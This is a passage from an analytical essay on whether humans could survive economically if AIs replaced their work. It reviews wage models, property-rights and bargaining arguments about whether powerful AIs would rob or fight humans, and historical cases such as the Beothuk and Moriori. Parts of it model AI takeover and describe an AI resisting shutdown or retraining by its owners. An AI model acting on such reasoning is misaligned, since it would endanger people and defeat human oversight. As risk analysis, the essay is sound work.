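Epoch AI accepts that technology may outpace this effect for years. But technical progress must eventually slow as it nears physical limits, while AIs may keep multiplying. The essay gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds are the writer's guesses, not results of the model.

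In an economy with only human workers, deaths from starvation wages make workers scarcer, which raises the survivors' pay. If AIs can replace people, this correction disappears, and wages can fall to the cost of running an AI and stay there no matter how many people die.

### Whether AI would be too busy to replace people

Noah Smith thinks people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at all of them. Suppose AI can use a certain amount of computing power to produce \$1,000 of value by seeing a patient or \$2,000 by doing engineering, while a human doctor produces \$200 by seeing the same patient. More value is produced if the doctor sees the patient and the computing power is used for engineering. Smith argues that people may pay more and more for human work as AI enriches the world.

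Whether people are priced out of the means of life depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to them, such as computing power. People do need energy, so if AI's owners could always turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up its price until people could not afford fuel or food. Smith doubts this would happen, because chips are hard to make for reasons that have little to do with energy. He notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. He also expects governments to step in before people starve.

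When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he emphasized the danger more. He wrote that the greater economic threat from AI is that it will take people's land and energy, rather than their jobs. He called for laws to stop data centres from using too much land or energy.

Smith's reasoning shows that people would have work, but not how much it would pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes this point about a similar argument, noting that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of their current wages. A doctor whose day of work is worth less than a day's food and housing has the same problem as the basket-weavers.

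### Whether people could buy the Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) makes a related argument against the view that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that could use all the Sun's light would give up about the same proportion by leaving the Earth's share to people as Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth \$170 billion, would by giving away \$77. But Arnault does not give \$77 to everyone who might want it.

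People can sell something only if a buyer wants it and cannot get it more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks people would have nothing like that to offer AIs. They would have to use the Earth's sunlight to produce something that AIs valued more than whatever AIs could make with the same light. He points out that comparative advantage assumes that every worker survives, whether or not the work pays enough to live on.

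Restrepo's figures suggest that wages alone would not be enough. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the upper figure, eight billion people together perform about 10²⁸. If wages are proportional to computing power, people's total pay would be too small a share of all income to buy the Earth's sunlight once machines performed about 2 × 10³⁷ operations a second. Restrepo puts current computing capacity at about 10²¹, but cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ for the distant future.

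People who owned even a tiny share of a large enough economy could afford the means of life. If an economy used all the Sun's light and had no other scarce resource, people who owned a billionth of everything could buy the Earth's sunlight twice over. They would need to own far less than that just to eat, since Yudkowsky estimates that human bodies use about 800 gigawatts in total, around one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

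Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to people who have only their labour to sell, or whose property AIs ignore. It also assumes that AIs do not care about people, as he acknowledges. He presents it only as a reply to those who argue that AIs would spare humans because the solar system is so large.

### Owning a share

The forecasts differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what is scarce and who owns it.

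| | Land and energy | Ownership | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Not scarce in the basic model | Concerns wages, whoever owns the machines | Depend on the race, and collapse if machines can do everything |
| Restrepo | Grow along with computing power | People own the computing power and the land, but perhaps unequally | Total stays above a low floor |
| Epoch AI | Land is fixed and energy is limited | Leaves out income from property and benefits | Probably fall below subsistence in the long run |
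| Smith | Chips limit AI before energy does | People own the AIs | Could stay high |
| Yudkowsky | AIs can use all the sunlight | People own nothing that AIs respect | Too low to buy sunlight |

None of these writers shows that market prices would starve everyone. Epoch AI says that people might live well on dividends, welfare or charity after their wages collapse.

Proposals for avoiding starvation would change different terms of the inequality. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, which would raise *b*, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), another model in which wages may collapse, also concludes that redistribution may become necessary. Smith's proposed limits on data centres would instead hold down *F*.

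The sums may be small compared with the wealth available. Suppose there are 100 plots, each renting for 15 a day, and 40 landless workers who each earn 10 a day. Each worker needs another 5 a day, for a total of 200, or about 13% of the rent.

Rivalry could make even a small tax hard to keep. If one country taxes computing power heavily, the owners of that computing power can build their next data centre in another country, so governments may need to agree on a rate. Such an agreement would require a kind of restraint that rivals lack when they do not cooperate. A single country can tax land more easily, because owners cannot move land abroad. Either tax helps only while governments still serve people whose work they no longer need.

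Prices alone could cause extinction only if everyone ran out of both income and land. A family that grows its own food on its own plot cannot starve because of market prices if it refuses to sell the land. But many small farmers in Bengal sold their land in 1943 to buy rice, and heirs may divide a plot until no share can feed anyone. A land tax that rises with rents could also force a family to sell, unless the tax exempts the land the family lives on.

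## Whether law among the strong protects the weak

A family that owns its plot can survive high grain prices, but only while other people respect its title. Suppose the herding families grow tired of cattle raids and, for their own protection, set up a council to punish theft. The foragers, who own a few fields, benefit from this law only if the council also punishes anyone who takes a forager's field.

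Several writers think powerful AIs would need law to deal with one another, and that the same law would protect humans.

### The case for one shared law

The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in 2009. He compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retired person has few skills to sell, so she should care less about her neighbours' values than about whether they obey the law and leave her property alone. Hanson thought people who could no longer do useful work should want the same from robots. He thought that if robots dealt with people under the same law that kept the peace among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

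Human society gives some support to the view that law among the strong protects the weak. People and states differ greatly in wealth and strength, yet the strong seldom kill the weak for their property. Courts that settle disputes without violence may explain this better than kindness does, since most people spend little of their income on strangers.

Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, uses Alaska to explain why the strong would obey a law they could easily break. He puts the state's wealth at about \$1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He expects AIs to reason the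 same way about robbing humans, even if humans have stopped working and live entirely on what they own.

Even a small fear of later losing their own property may be enough to deter powerful AIs from seizing what humans own. Suppose humans own 1% of everything and ten AIs own 9.9% each. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each ends up with 10%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points. An AI would lose on average by taking part if doing so raised its chance of later losing everything by more than 1 percentage point. If humans owned only a thousandth of 1%, the threshold would be a thousandth of a percentage point. An AI that could keep the whole 1% for itself would be harder to deter, since it would lose on average only if the added risk were above about 9 percentage points.

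The argument is weakest where it assumes that robbing humans would raise the risk to the AIs themselves. A law that stripped Alaskans of their rights would alarm Texans because both are citizens, but AIs might see humans as a separate case.

Assadi also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and took crops from peasants. Economic activity collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. However, the civil war caused some of the damage. The Bolsheviks were also robbing the people who produced the country's food and goods, whereas robbing people who produced nothing would reduce output only if it frightened the producers.

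### Narrower rules about who may own property

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs would gain more than they lost by switching to a rule that left humans out. He considers three such rules.

If a single superintelligent AI ruled, only it would own anything, and no other powerful agent would be around to learn from its thefts. Assadi thinks this could happen if AI improved itself extremely fast, and he puts the chance of such rapid improvement at 5 to 10%. Otherwise, he expects AIs to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a long time, during which they would work within human property law and come to depend on it.

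Another rule would allow only agents with superhuman skill at coordination to own property. Assadi replies that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but does not rob him. This example is weaker than it looks, because both are subject to a government stronger than Amazon. If Amazon ran the courts, the example would be better evidence of what happens to weak agents.

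The remaining rule would let all AIs, and only AIs, own property. Assadi doubts that AIs would settle on it, because most divisions within a society never lead to conflict, and rival groups might each contain both humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights would be the surest way to unite them against humans. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. He therefore wants AIs to have property rights, so that they would have something to lose in a revolution.

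*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) gives a reason to agree with him about exclusion. It compares an economy in which a public authority enforces property rights with one in which the powerful control the trades of the less powerful. The lawful economy is usually better for people as a whole, but some may prefer the lawless one, for example if the market bars them from work they could do outside it. An AI that could not legally own or sell anything would be in this position.

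### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar proposal from different reasoning. They argue that under present law, humans and human-level AIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If an AI's goals differed somewhat from those of the company that owned it, the company would want to turn it off or retrain it. The AI would try to prevent this, which would give people more reason to attack it.

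Threatening to punish the AI would achieve little, since it would already expect people to turn it off. A promise never to turn it off would be hard to believe, because people might change their minds as AIs grew more capable. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose many small contracts, such as people giving an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more makes peace worth more to them than victory. AIs would need the rights to make contracts, own what they earned and sue those who harmed them, which corporations already have.

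The argument depends on how much trade is worth. Suppose an AI could seize everything humans own, worth 100, with no cost or risk. If it traded instead, it would gain *g* a year, and each year it values the next year's income at 95% of the present year's. Peace is then worth

*g* + 0.95*g* + 0.95²*g* + … = 20*g*,

so the AI prefers peace if *g* is more than 5. Now add rival AIs, and suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one of them robs the humans first. The factor of 0.95 falls to 0.855, and trade must bring in more than 14.5 a year. An AI that expects others to break the peace has less reason to keep it.

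A law that restrained the rivals would bring the figure back towards 5. But if humans had nothing left to sell, *g* would be zero and contract law would not help. Salib and Goldstein think that people will have something to offer for longer than many expect. Assadi's argument rests on the AIs' fear for their own property, so it does not depend on humans having anything to sell.

### Why a bargain may fail

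War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some division of them that both would prefer to fighting.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks why humans and AIs might fight anyway.

Suppose AIs and humans compete for a pot worth 1. The AIs win a war with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot. If they fight, the AIs' expected payoff is *p*(1 − *d*) and the humans' is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, each side's expected payoff is 0.4, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4 to war.

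A peaceful bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects war to yield it 0.56 of the pot, and no division gives both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from.

A bargain may also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the pot pays out 1 now and 1 later, and a war fought now would decide who gets both payments and cut each by a fifth. Humans would win 90% of the time now, but only 10% of the time later. If they fight now, they can expect 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. If they wait, the AIs can expect to take 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the later payment by force, so humans can keep at most 0.28 of it. Even if the AIs gave up the whole first payment, humans would get only 1.28 by waiting. Humans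 therefore attack, although both sides could have done better if the AIs had been able to commit to leaving humans more of the later payment.

Once a war begins, the two sides may also fail to limit it. Human enemies often stop at a coast or a border, or refrain from using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to recognise the same limit. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back makes sense only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same.

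Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power. He says it does not apply to vastly stronger ones, just as it does not apply to people who step on ant-hills. His formula shows why. If the AIs are certain to win, *p* is 1 and they can get 1 − *d* by fighting, so they will concede at most *d*, the cost of the war. Weak agents who can bargain may get as much as *d*, but this may be less than they need to live.

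### A law that stops at the weak

One reply to Hanson comes from colonial history. European powers fought one another constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American who signed treaties and relied on the balance of power, expecting to benefit from whatever laws kept the peace in Europe, would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about property with the example of a farmer and his hen, where the farmer owns the eggs and the hen does not.

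The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, but President Jackson's government took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and a lack of police to keep settlers out. He thinks the policy also harmed other Americans, because it made Native nations less willing to trust American offers and made the wars with them worse. But that harm came from the people the law had failed to protect, and white farmers had little reason to think that their own land would be taken next.

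Assadi answers that the worst seizures happened when separate societies met suddenly, and he gives Tasmania as the hardest case for his view. AIs, by contrast, might develop inside human institutions and own shares in the same companies as people. Excluding humans would then be harder, because a court would have to decide which owners of each company to stop recognising. It would still be possible, because humans and AIs would usually be easy to tell apart.

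The colonial comparison shows that law among strong powers can leave out the weak, but it does not show that exclusion leads to extinction, since most colonised peoples survived. Powers that divide land peacefully are also already cooperating in part, so the comparison does not fully fit powers that do not cooperate.

### Ten units in the jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes a society without law. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one and loses nothing by doing so. Agents do not form coalitions. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) explains that people in this jungle hold things but do not own them, so a weaker agent moves out of its home when a stronger one comes to take it.

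The jungle is stable when no agent wants anything that a weaker agent holds. Letting the strongest agent choose first, then the next strongest, and so on, produces this outcome.

| Most that a strong agent can hold | Strongest | Second | Third | Left for the weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| No limit | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the weak agent survives without law, trade or kindness if one unit is enough to live on, because the strong agents already hold as much as they can. A fourth strong agent with the same limit would take the last unit. The weak agent's survival therefore depends on the number of strong agents multiplied by the most that each can hold.

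Piccione and Rubinstein justify the limit by arguing that nobody can consume an infinite amount. They accept that people's desire for wealth may have no limit, since wealth also brings status and influence, but they leave this out of the model. The limit could also represent how much an agent can guard. It is uncertain whether either kind of limit would apply to AIs, because an AI with the open-ended goals that Mohseni assumes might never have enough, and one that could copy itself might always be able to guard more.

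When the limit is 4, the outcome is efficient in the economists' sense, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. It is efficient even though the weak agent starves, because that agent could eat only if a strong one gave something up.

Suppose a law gave each of the four agents in the same example 2.5 units. Agents who did not yet know their rank would probably welcome it, since in the jungle each would have a one in four chance of getting nothing. Carbajal and colleagues prove a similar result for a jungle in which chance decides who is powerful after people have chosen their occupations. If everyone is otherwise identical and makes the same choice in the jungle, nobody prefers the jungle to the market.

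But AIs that were already stronger than people would know their rank. In the example, the two strongest would get 4 units each in the jungle and only 2.5 under the law. The third strong agent would want a law, since it would get only 2 in the jungle. But it would get 3⅓ under a law that shared the food among the strong alone. It too would therefore rather leave the weak out, unless it feared it might be next to lose its rights.

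### Fear of being next

A second model, from Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006), includes that fear. Agents can join forces, and any coalition can rob a less powerful one at no cost and without fail. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth. Rowat and Kerber state the rule precisely in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (2014). A change can happen if the agents who gain from it have more power than those who lose, and anyone whose wealth stays the same takes no side.

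Suppose three agents share ten units equally. Any two can rob the third and end up with 5 each. Neither can then rob the other, so the robbery stops. If four agents have 2.5 each, two of them cannot rob the other two, because the sides are equal. Three could rob the fourth, but this would leave three equal owners, and two of those could then rob the third. An agent who looks ahead may therefore refuse to join in. Assadi's argument works for four agents but fails for three, because two robbers can be sure they will be safe from each other.

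A weak agent may also survive because others fear how powerful its robber would become. Suppose A has 5 units, and B and C have 2.5 each. A is powerful enough to rob C, but it would then have 7.5 units and could rob B. B therefore sides with C, and together they match A.

Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, studied a closely related game in which a coalition with more than half the wealth can take everything. He found that wealth is in balance if one agent has exactly half, or if the number of agents sharing it equally is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Wealth is therefore also in balance when one agent owns everything. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) adds that the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient division of wealth.

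C survives partly because its own 2.5 units count in its defence. Suppose instead that C is truly weak, so its wealth gives it no power but would give power to whoever took it. C then loses everything, either to A, which B alone cannot stop, or to B, which can rob C first and so reach 5 units, level with A.

Fear does deter a lone robber if the strong are evenly matched. Suppose A and B have 4 units each and C, again without any power, has 2. If A took both of C's units, it would have 6 and could rob B, so B has good reason to stop it. But if A and B take one unit each, they have 5 each and neither is more dangerous to the other than before. They don't need to agree to this. If A starts taking from C, B can protect itself by taking just as fast. Rival empires may have divided up other peoples' land in this way.

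For their main results, Rowat and Kerber assume that an agent's power depends only on wealth and numbers, not on who the agent is. This assumption suits a world of equals but leaves out the difference between strong and weak that matters here.

Fear also protects the weak only if the strong predict one another well. Dutta and Vohra (2016), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, give an example in which two agents begin with 1 each, and the first can start a change that the second will finish. The second can finish it so that both get 10, or so that the first gets nothing and the second gets 20. The first should leave things alone, because the second would choose to get 20. If the second agent's two payoffs were swapped, the first should go ahead, because it would get 10. An AI would spare humans for the same reason the first agent holds back if it expected thefts to spread beyond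 humans, but it would have no such reason if it expected them to stop there.

Jordan's model probably exaggerates the fear that a robber will grow too powerful, because in it even a tiny gain can let one agent overpower another. If A and B have 4.95 each and C has 0.1, taking C's 0.1 gives A enough power to rob B of everything. In real life fighting hurts both sides and its outcome is uncertain, so B is unlikely to go to war over so small an amount. As the property of the weak shrinks, their neighbours therefore have less reason for this fear. The fear of setting a precedent may last longer, because it does not depend on how much the robber gains.

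### Law is a form of cooperation

Strong agents that enforce a common law are cooperating in one of the four senses used here. Anyone who says that AIs would keep a common law is therefore saying that they would cooperate. That may be true, and the law may keep people safe, but this doesn't show that people would be safe without it.

According to the argument from law, the weak survive because the strong cooperate, which even lends the claim some support. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the hope that AIs will be too divided to act together, because AIs that could write laws, detect offences and punish offenders would have much of what they needed to act jointly against humans. Hanson's view isn't contradictory, since agents with different goals can still use the same courts, but his hope rests on the AIs' agreement about law rather than on their rivalry.

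### When cooperation is partial

Few real groups are fully lawful or fully lawless. A council that protects only herders may leave the foragers worse off than no council would, because it stops the raids that kept the herds small.

Whether the powerful protect an agent may depend on whether that agent can threaten them. *A model of equilibrium institutions* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2010) describes a society in which those in power make rules for their own benefit, restrained only by the threat of rebellion. When people can invest, the rulers share power with a larger group. This makes it harder for them to break a promise to respect property, so people are more willing to invest. All the agents in this model start out alike, so anyone might join a rebellion. Weak agents who could neither rebel nor invest anything useful would give the powerful neither of these reasons to include them.

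A law may also protect the weak without protecting everything they need. The council might protect the foragers' fields while letting anyone drain the stream that waters them. Humans could keep legal title to their farms while AIs that owned the neighbouring land heated the air or blocked the sunlight. Property law would save the humans only if it prohibited such damage.

Finally, some of the strong may stay outside the law. In the earlier example, a plain yields 100 units of plant food, and ten families take 9.5 each, leaving 5 for the foragers, who need 10. If a law cuts every family to 9 units, the foragers have exactly enough. If one family ignores the law and still takes 9.5, the foragers fall half a unit short. The other nine could cut their own take to 8.9, which would leave 10.4, but the family outside the law could then take more. To keep the foragers alive, the nine would have to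 stop that family as well as restrain themselves, and they might not think the foragers are worth a fight.

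## Peoples destroyed by newcomers who had no common plan

As in the example of the foragers on the plain, real newcomers have often taken the land and food of smaller peoples without agreeing among themselves to destroy them, and some of those peoples came close to dying out. Four well-known cases are the Beothuk of Newfoundland, the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, the Native peoples of California and the Moriori of the Chatham Islands. These cases support the claim only if the newcomers acted separately and the deaths came from losing land and food rather than from disease or an army.

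The Tasmanians, Californians and Moriori have living descendants, and the Beothuk probably do too. None of the four is therefore a clear case of extinction under the definition used here.

### The Beothuk of Newfoundland

The Beothuk hunted, fished and gathered over most of Newfoundland, an island off eastern Canada. Nobody counted them, and estimates of their population when Europeans arrived around 1500 vary. *Dorset Pre-Inuit and Beothuk foodways in Newfoundland* (Harris, Duggan and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of 500 to 1,000, falling to perhaps 350 by the mid-eighteenth century. Adhikari, in *Now We Are Natives* (2023), thinks there were 1,000 to 1,500, and the historian Leslie Upton assumed about 2,000.

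It was hard to live on the island without food from the sea. Pastore (1989), in *The Collapse of the Beothuk World*, notes that it had only 14 native species of land mammal, and no moose or deer to eat when the caribou failed to appear. At least three earlier populations had died out there before Europeans came, probably because their food supply changed.

Several groups then took the coast piece by piece. The French had settled at Placentia by 1662, and the English lived year-round in Trinity Bay by 1675. These settlements cut the Beothuk off from the harbour seals of Placentia Bay and the caribou that crossed the narrow neck of land between the two bays. Inuit moved into the strait to the north. By the middle of the eighteenth century the Mi'kmaq, some of whom had lost their own land to settlers on the mainland, were using the south of the island. Britain and France fought repeated wars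 in these years, and the French also clashed with the Inuit. None of these groups needed the whole island, but together they left the Beothuk little more than the interior.

British settlers did the most damage. Their number rose from about 500 in 1700 to 10,000 in 1750 and 60,000 in 1828. They blocked rivers with nets and weirs to catch salmon, killed seabirds for feathers and trapped animals for fur. In the early 1720s the Beothuk destroyed some of the weirs and killed several workers. The owners hired armed guards, and by the 1770s the Beothuk could hardly reach the salmon.

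Bones confirm part of this story, because food from the sea and food from the land leave different chemical traces in them. Harris and colleagues compared 13 Beothuk who lived before 1700 with 15 who lived later. They estimate that land animals supplied about 22% of the earlier group's protein and 35% of the later group's, while the share from seals and other animals of the open sea fell from 24% to 15%. These estimates have wide margins of error. The loss was uneven, since some people buried on the coast after 1700 had eaten much as their ancestors did.

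The Beothuk suffered their worst hunger in the interior. At one late camp on the Exploits River, almost all the animal bones were from caribou, which they were apparently trying to hunt all year. Mourners wrapped one child of this period in a woman's legging made from five pieces of skin, most of them patched.

Settlers also killed Beothuk directly. From the 1760s, fishermen and trappers usually shot at any Beothuk they met, including women and children. In the winter of 1781, the salmon merchant John Peyton and two companions attacked a camp of probably more than 50 people. The three men shot many of the people running away, then burned the houses and plundered the stores, which left the survivors without food or shelter in the snow.

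The state did little to help or hinder. The governor was a naval officer who spent a few weeks in Newfoundland each summer. From the 1760s, governors issued proclamations against harming the Beothuk, but no court convicted anyone of it. Between 1784 and 1799, several officials and others asked the British government for measures such as a reserve and naval patrols, but it ignored or rejected every proposal.

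Disease appears in the record only near the end. In January 1811 a naval party under Lieutenant David Buchan, sent to make peace, spent a few hours with a band that looked healthy. Shanawdithit, who was a child in the camp, later said that 22 of its 72 members died within two years and that only 31 remained by 1819. Adhikari infers that Buchan's men had brought tuberculosis, which later killed Shanawdithit. She blamed the deaths in the band on hardship and want. Both explanations could be true, since hungry people are more likely to die of tuberculosis.

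Historians disagree about how much weight to give the killings. Adhikari calls the Beothuk's destruction genocide, because settlers intended much of the harm and the British government knew of it. Pastore puts more weight on the loss of the coast and on the Beothuk's decision to avoid trade. Upton found that the Beothuk declined no faster than other Native peoples in the region.

If there were 350 Beothuk in 1750 and none in 1829, their population fell by an average of only four or five people a year. Either a few shootings a year or a few children dying of hunger each winter could account for that decline, so these figures don't establish the cause.

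### Tasmania

Britain founded a colony in Tasmania in 1803. Estimates of the Aboriginal population at that time run from 3,000 to 10,000. The historian Lyndall Ryan favours about 7,000, while Nicholas Clements favours 3,000 to 4,000.

The colony was small until settlers began raising sheep on a large scale. Between 1817 and 1824, the number of colonists rose from about 2,000 to more than 12,000. The government granted them the open grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo. Sealers on the coast and stockmen inland abducted women, so the clans that were losing their land also had fewer children.

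In the Black War, from the mid-1820s to 1832, colonists killed some 600 to 900 Aboriginal people and lost more than 200 of their own. Private individuals did much of the killing. In February 1828, four employees of a sheep company reportedly shot about 30 people gathering food at Cape Grim, after Aboriginal people had attacked the company's sheep. The governor did not hear about it for almost two years.

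The government also organised force. It declared martial law in 1828, and in October 1830 it sent about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a cordon, known as the Black Line, to drive the remaining clans out of the settled districts. In seven weeks they captured only two people.

George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, had more success by travelling among the survivors and persuading them to surrender. The government then exiled about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died, many from lung disease. By 1847 only 47 remained there.

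In 2002 the writer Keith Windschuttle argued that colonists had killed only about 120 Aboriginal people in Tasmania and that disease had caused most of the deaths. Lyndall Ryan and other historians replied that he counted only killings with firm documentary proof, though the killers often had reason to conceal what they had done. There is also little evidence of epidemics on the main island before about 1829, by which time most of the Aboriginal population was gone.

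### California

About 150,000 Native people lived in California when the United States began its conquest in 1846. By 1870 about 30,000 were left.

The discovery of gold in California in 1848 brought hundreds of thousands of newcomers, most of whom came to make their own fortunes. Mining filled the salmon streams with mud, and cattle and pigs ate the seeds and acorns that Native people used to gather. Hungry people who killed livestock risked an attack on their whole village.

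Estimates of how many Native people the newcomers killed vary widely. The historian Gary Clayton Anderson thinks they killed no more than 2,000 and calls it ethnic cleansing. Sherburne Cook earlier counted about 4,300 deaths. Benjamin Madley, who calls the killing genocide, counts between 9,492 and 16,094 from 1846 to 1873. By his lower figures, vigilantes did about two-thirds of the killing, and the state militia and the US Army did the rest.

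The vigilantes and militias were local and followed no general plan, but public money kept many of the expeditions going. California issued bonds to pay and supply volunteer companies, and Congress later repaid much of the cost. In Round Valley, the home of the Yuki people, settlers and militias killed more than 1,000 people between 1856 and 1859, with state funding. About 300 Yuki survived.

State law helped the newcomers take Native people as well as land. The newcomers forced 10,000 to 27,000 Native people to work for them, including 4,000 to 7,000 children. If a council of herders allowed its members to kidnap foragers, that would be the same kind of law.

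### The Moriori

The Moriori, a Polynesian people, had lived for centuries on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. By 1835, diseases brought by European sealers had reduced their number to about 1,660.

That year about 900 Māori from two groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship in two voyages. Wars fought with muskets had pushed them off their own land. The Moriori met and decided to keep their old law against killing, which they traced to a sixteenth-century chief named Nunuku-whenua. The newcomers killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest.

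The two groups of conquerors had planned the migration together, but they soon came into conflict. Ngāti Tama, who were most of the passengers on the first voyage, broke an agreement by taking the best areas before most of Ngāti Mutunga had landed. They also kept Ngāti Mutunga from trading with visiting whalers. Ngāti Mutunga besieged Ngāti Tama in about 1840 and won the land.

This war did not help the Moriori. Both sides kept them as slaves and fought over land that the Moriori had already lost. Many of the fighters had relatives on the other side, so the fighting was restrained and did not weaken the conquerors much.

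By 1862 only about 100 Moriori were alive. Most of the others had died in slavery, from disease, overwork and what their elders described as despair. Their masters also forbade them to marry one another, so few children were born to replace the dead.

### The peoples who lived on bison

The hide hunters who nearly exterminated the bison had no common plan either, and they destroyed the main food of many peoples on the Great Plains. People in these nations had been among the tallest in the world, but the economists Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones found that those born after the slaughter had none of this height advantage. By the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher than in Native nations that had never relied on bison, and income per person is still about 25% lower.

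In the winter of 1883–84, several hundred Blackfeet starved to death in Montana after the bison disappeared and government rations ran short. The Plains nations survived, partly because the government usually provided some food, whereas nobody gave the Beothuk rations when they lost their main food. But the government fed the Plains peoples on reservations and on its own terms, so they lost much of their control over their future.

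### Killing, hunger and disease

In the three cases with usable figures, direct killing accounts for a minority of the population loss.

| | Before | After | Killed directly | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 3,000–10,000 in 1803 | About 200 in exile in the 1830s | 600–900 in the Black War | 6–32% |
| Californians | About 150,000 in 1846 | About 30,000 in 1870 | 2,000–16,100 | 2–13% |
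| Moriori | About 1,660 in 1835 | About 100 in 1862 | About 300 | 19% |

These shares understate the effect of violence. Raiders who burned a winter food store could starve more people than they shot. The Tasmanian figure also leaves out killings before the Black War, and the number in exile leaves out women living with sealers.

The rest of the loss came from disease, hunger, forced labour and fewer births, whose effects are hard to separate. Disease is the main difficulty because, if germs would have killed most of these people anyway, their deaths are weak evidence about what happens when strong agents take what weak ones need.

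But epidemics and land seizures make each other worse. Suppose an epidemic kills 300 people out of 1,000. If the survivors keep their land and grow by 1% a year, they will number 1,000 again in about 36 years. If newcomers take so much land that the survivors shrink by 1% a year instead, fewer than 500 will remain after 36 years. The epidemic alone would not explain that decline, because the people would have recovered from it if they had kept their land.

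Disease also cannot explain why some populations fell so quickly after a particular event. The Moriori had lived through the sealers' diseases for about 30 years when Māori invaded their islands in 1835, and they lost over nine-tenths of their people in the next 27 years.

### Who removes the last survivors

Uncoordinated seizure explains much of the decline in Tasmania and California, but organised force also caused much of it near the end. The colonial government exiled the last Tasmanian clans, and public money paid for many of the militia expeditions in California. On the Chatham Islands, two groups acted together from the start.

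One reason may be that the last survivors, like the last antelope, are expensive to find. They have usually retreated to rough country, and anyone who attacks them may be killed. Suppose 100 ranchers would each gain $10 if someone drove a small band out of the hills, and the expedition would cost $200. Together they would gain $1,000, but no rancher would pay $200 to gain $10, and each would rather let someone else pay. A government could fund the expedition by taxing each rancher $2. Strong agents who cannot cooperate may therefore leave the last survivors alone, even when every one of those agents wants the survivors gone.

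A refuge protects a people only if it can feed them. The last Beothuk bands were hard to find, and no government paid anyone to hunt them, but the interior of Newfoundland had too little food. Of the four cases, theirs therefore best supports the claim that uncoordinated newcomers can destroy a people. Even there, the settlers cooperated in part, though far less than the colonists of Tasmania. They had peace with one another and some law, and they sometimes formed gangs to attack the Beothuk.

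### Peoples declared extinct

Newfoundlanders long called Shanawdithit, who died in 1829, the last of the Beothuk. She had said that about a dozen people from her band were alive when settlers captured her in 1823. Mi'kmaq and Innu oral traditions describe Beothuk who joined their communities through marriage or capture.

Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. A 2020 study by the biologist Steven Carr found that some living Native people carry lineages like those in Beothuk remains. Adhikari takes such work as confirmation that Beothuk genes survive. But the study used DNA that passes only from mothers to children, and neighbouring peoples had intermarried for centuries, so some of these lineages may come from relatives of the Beothuk instead.

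Adhikari separates extinction from genocide, which destroys a people as a working society even if some members survive. He argues that the word "extinction" has done harm in Newfoundland. Settlers who believed that the island's only Native people, the Beothuk, were gone could regard the land as ownerless and themselves as its rightful heirs, and could dismiss the Mi'kmaq as latecomers with no claim to it. Until the 1970s, schools taught that the French had paid Mi'kmaq to kill Beothuk, a story for which Pastore found no direct evidence.

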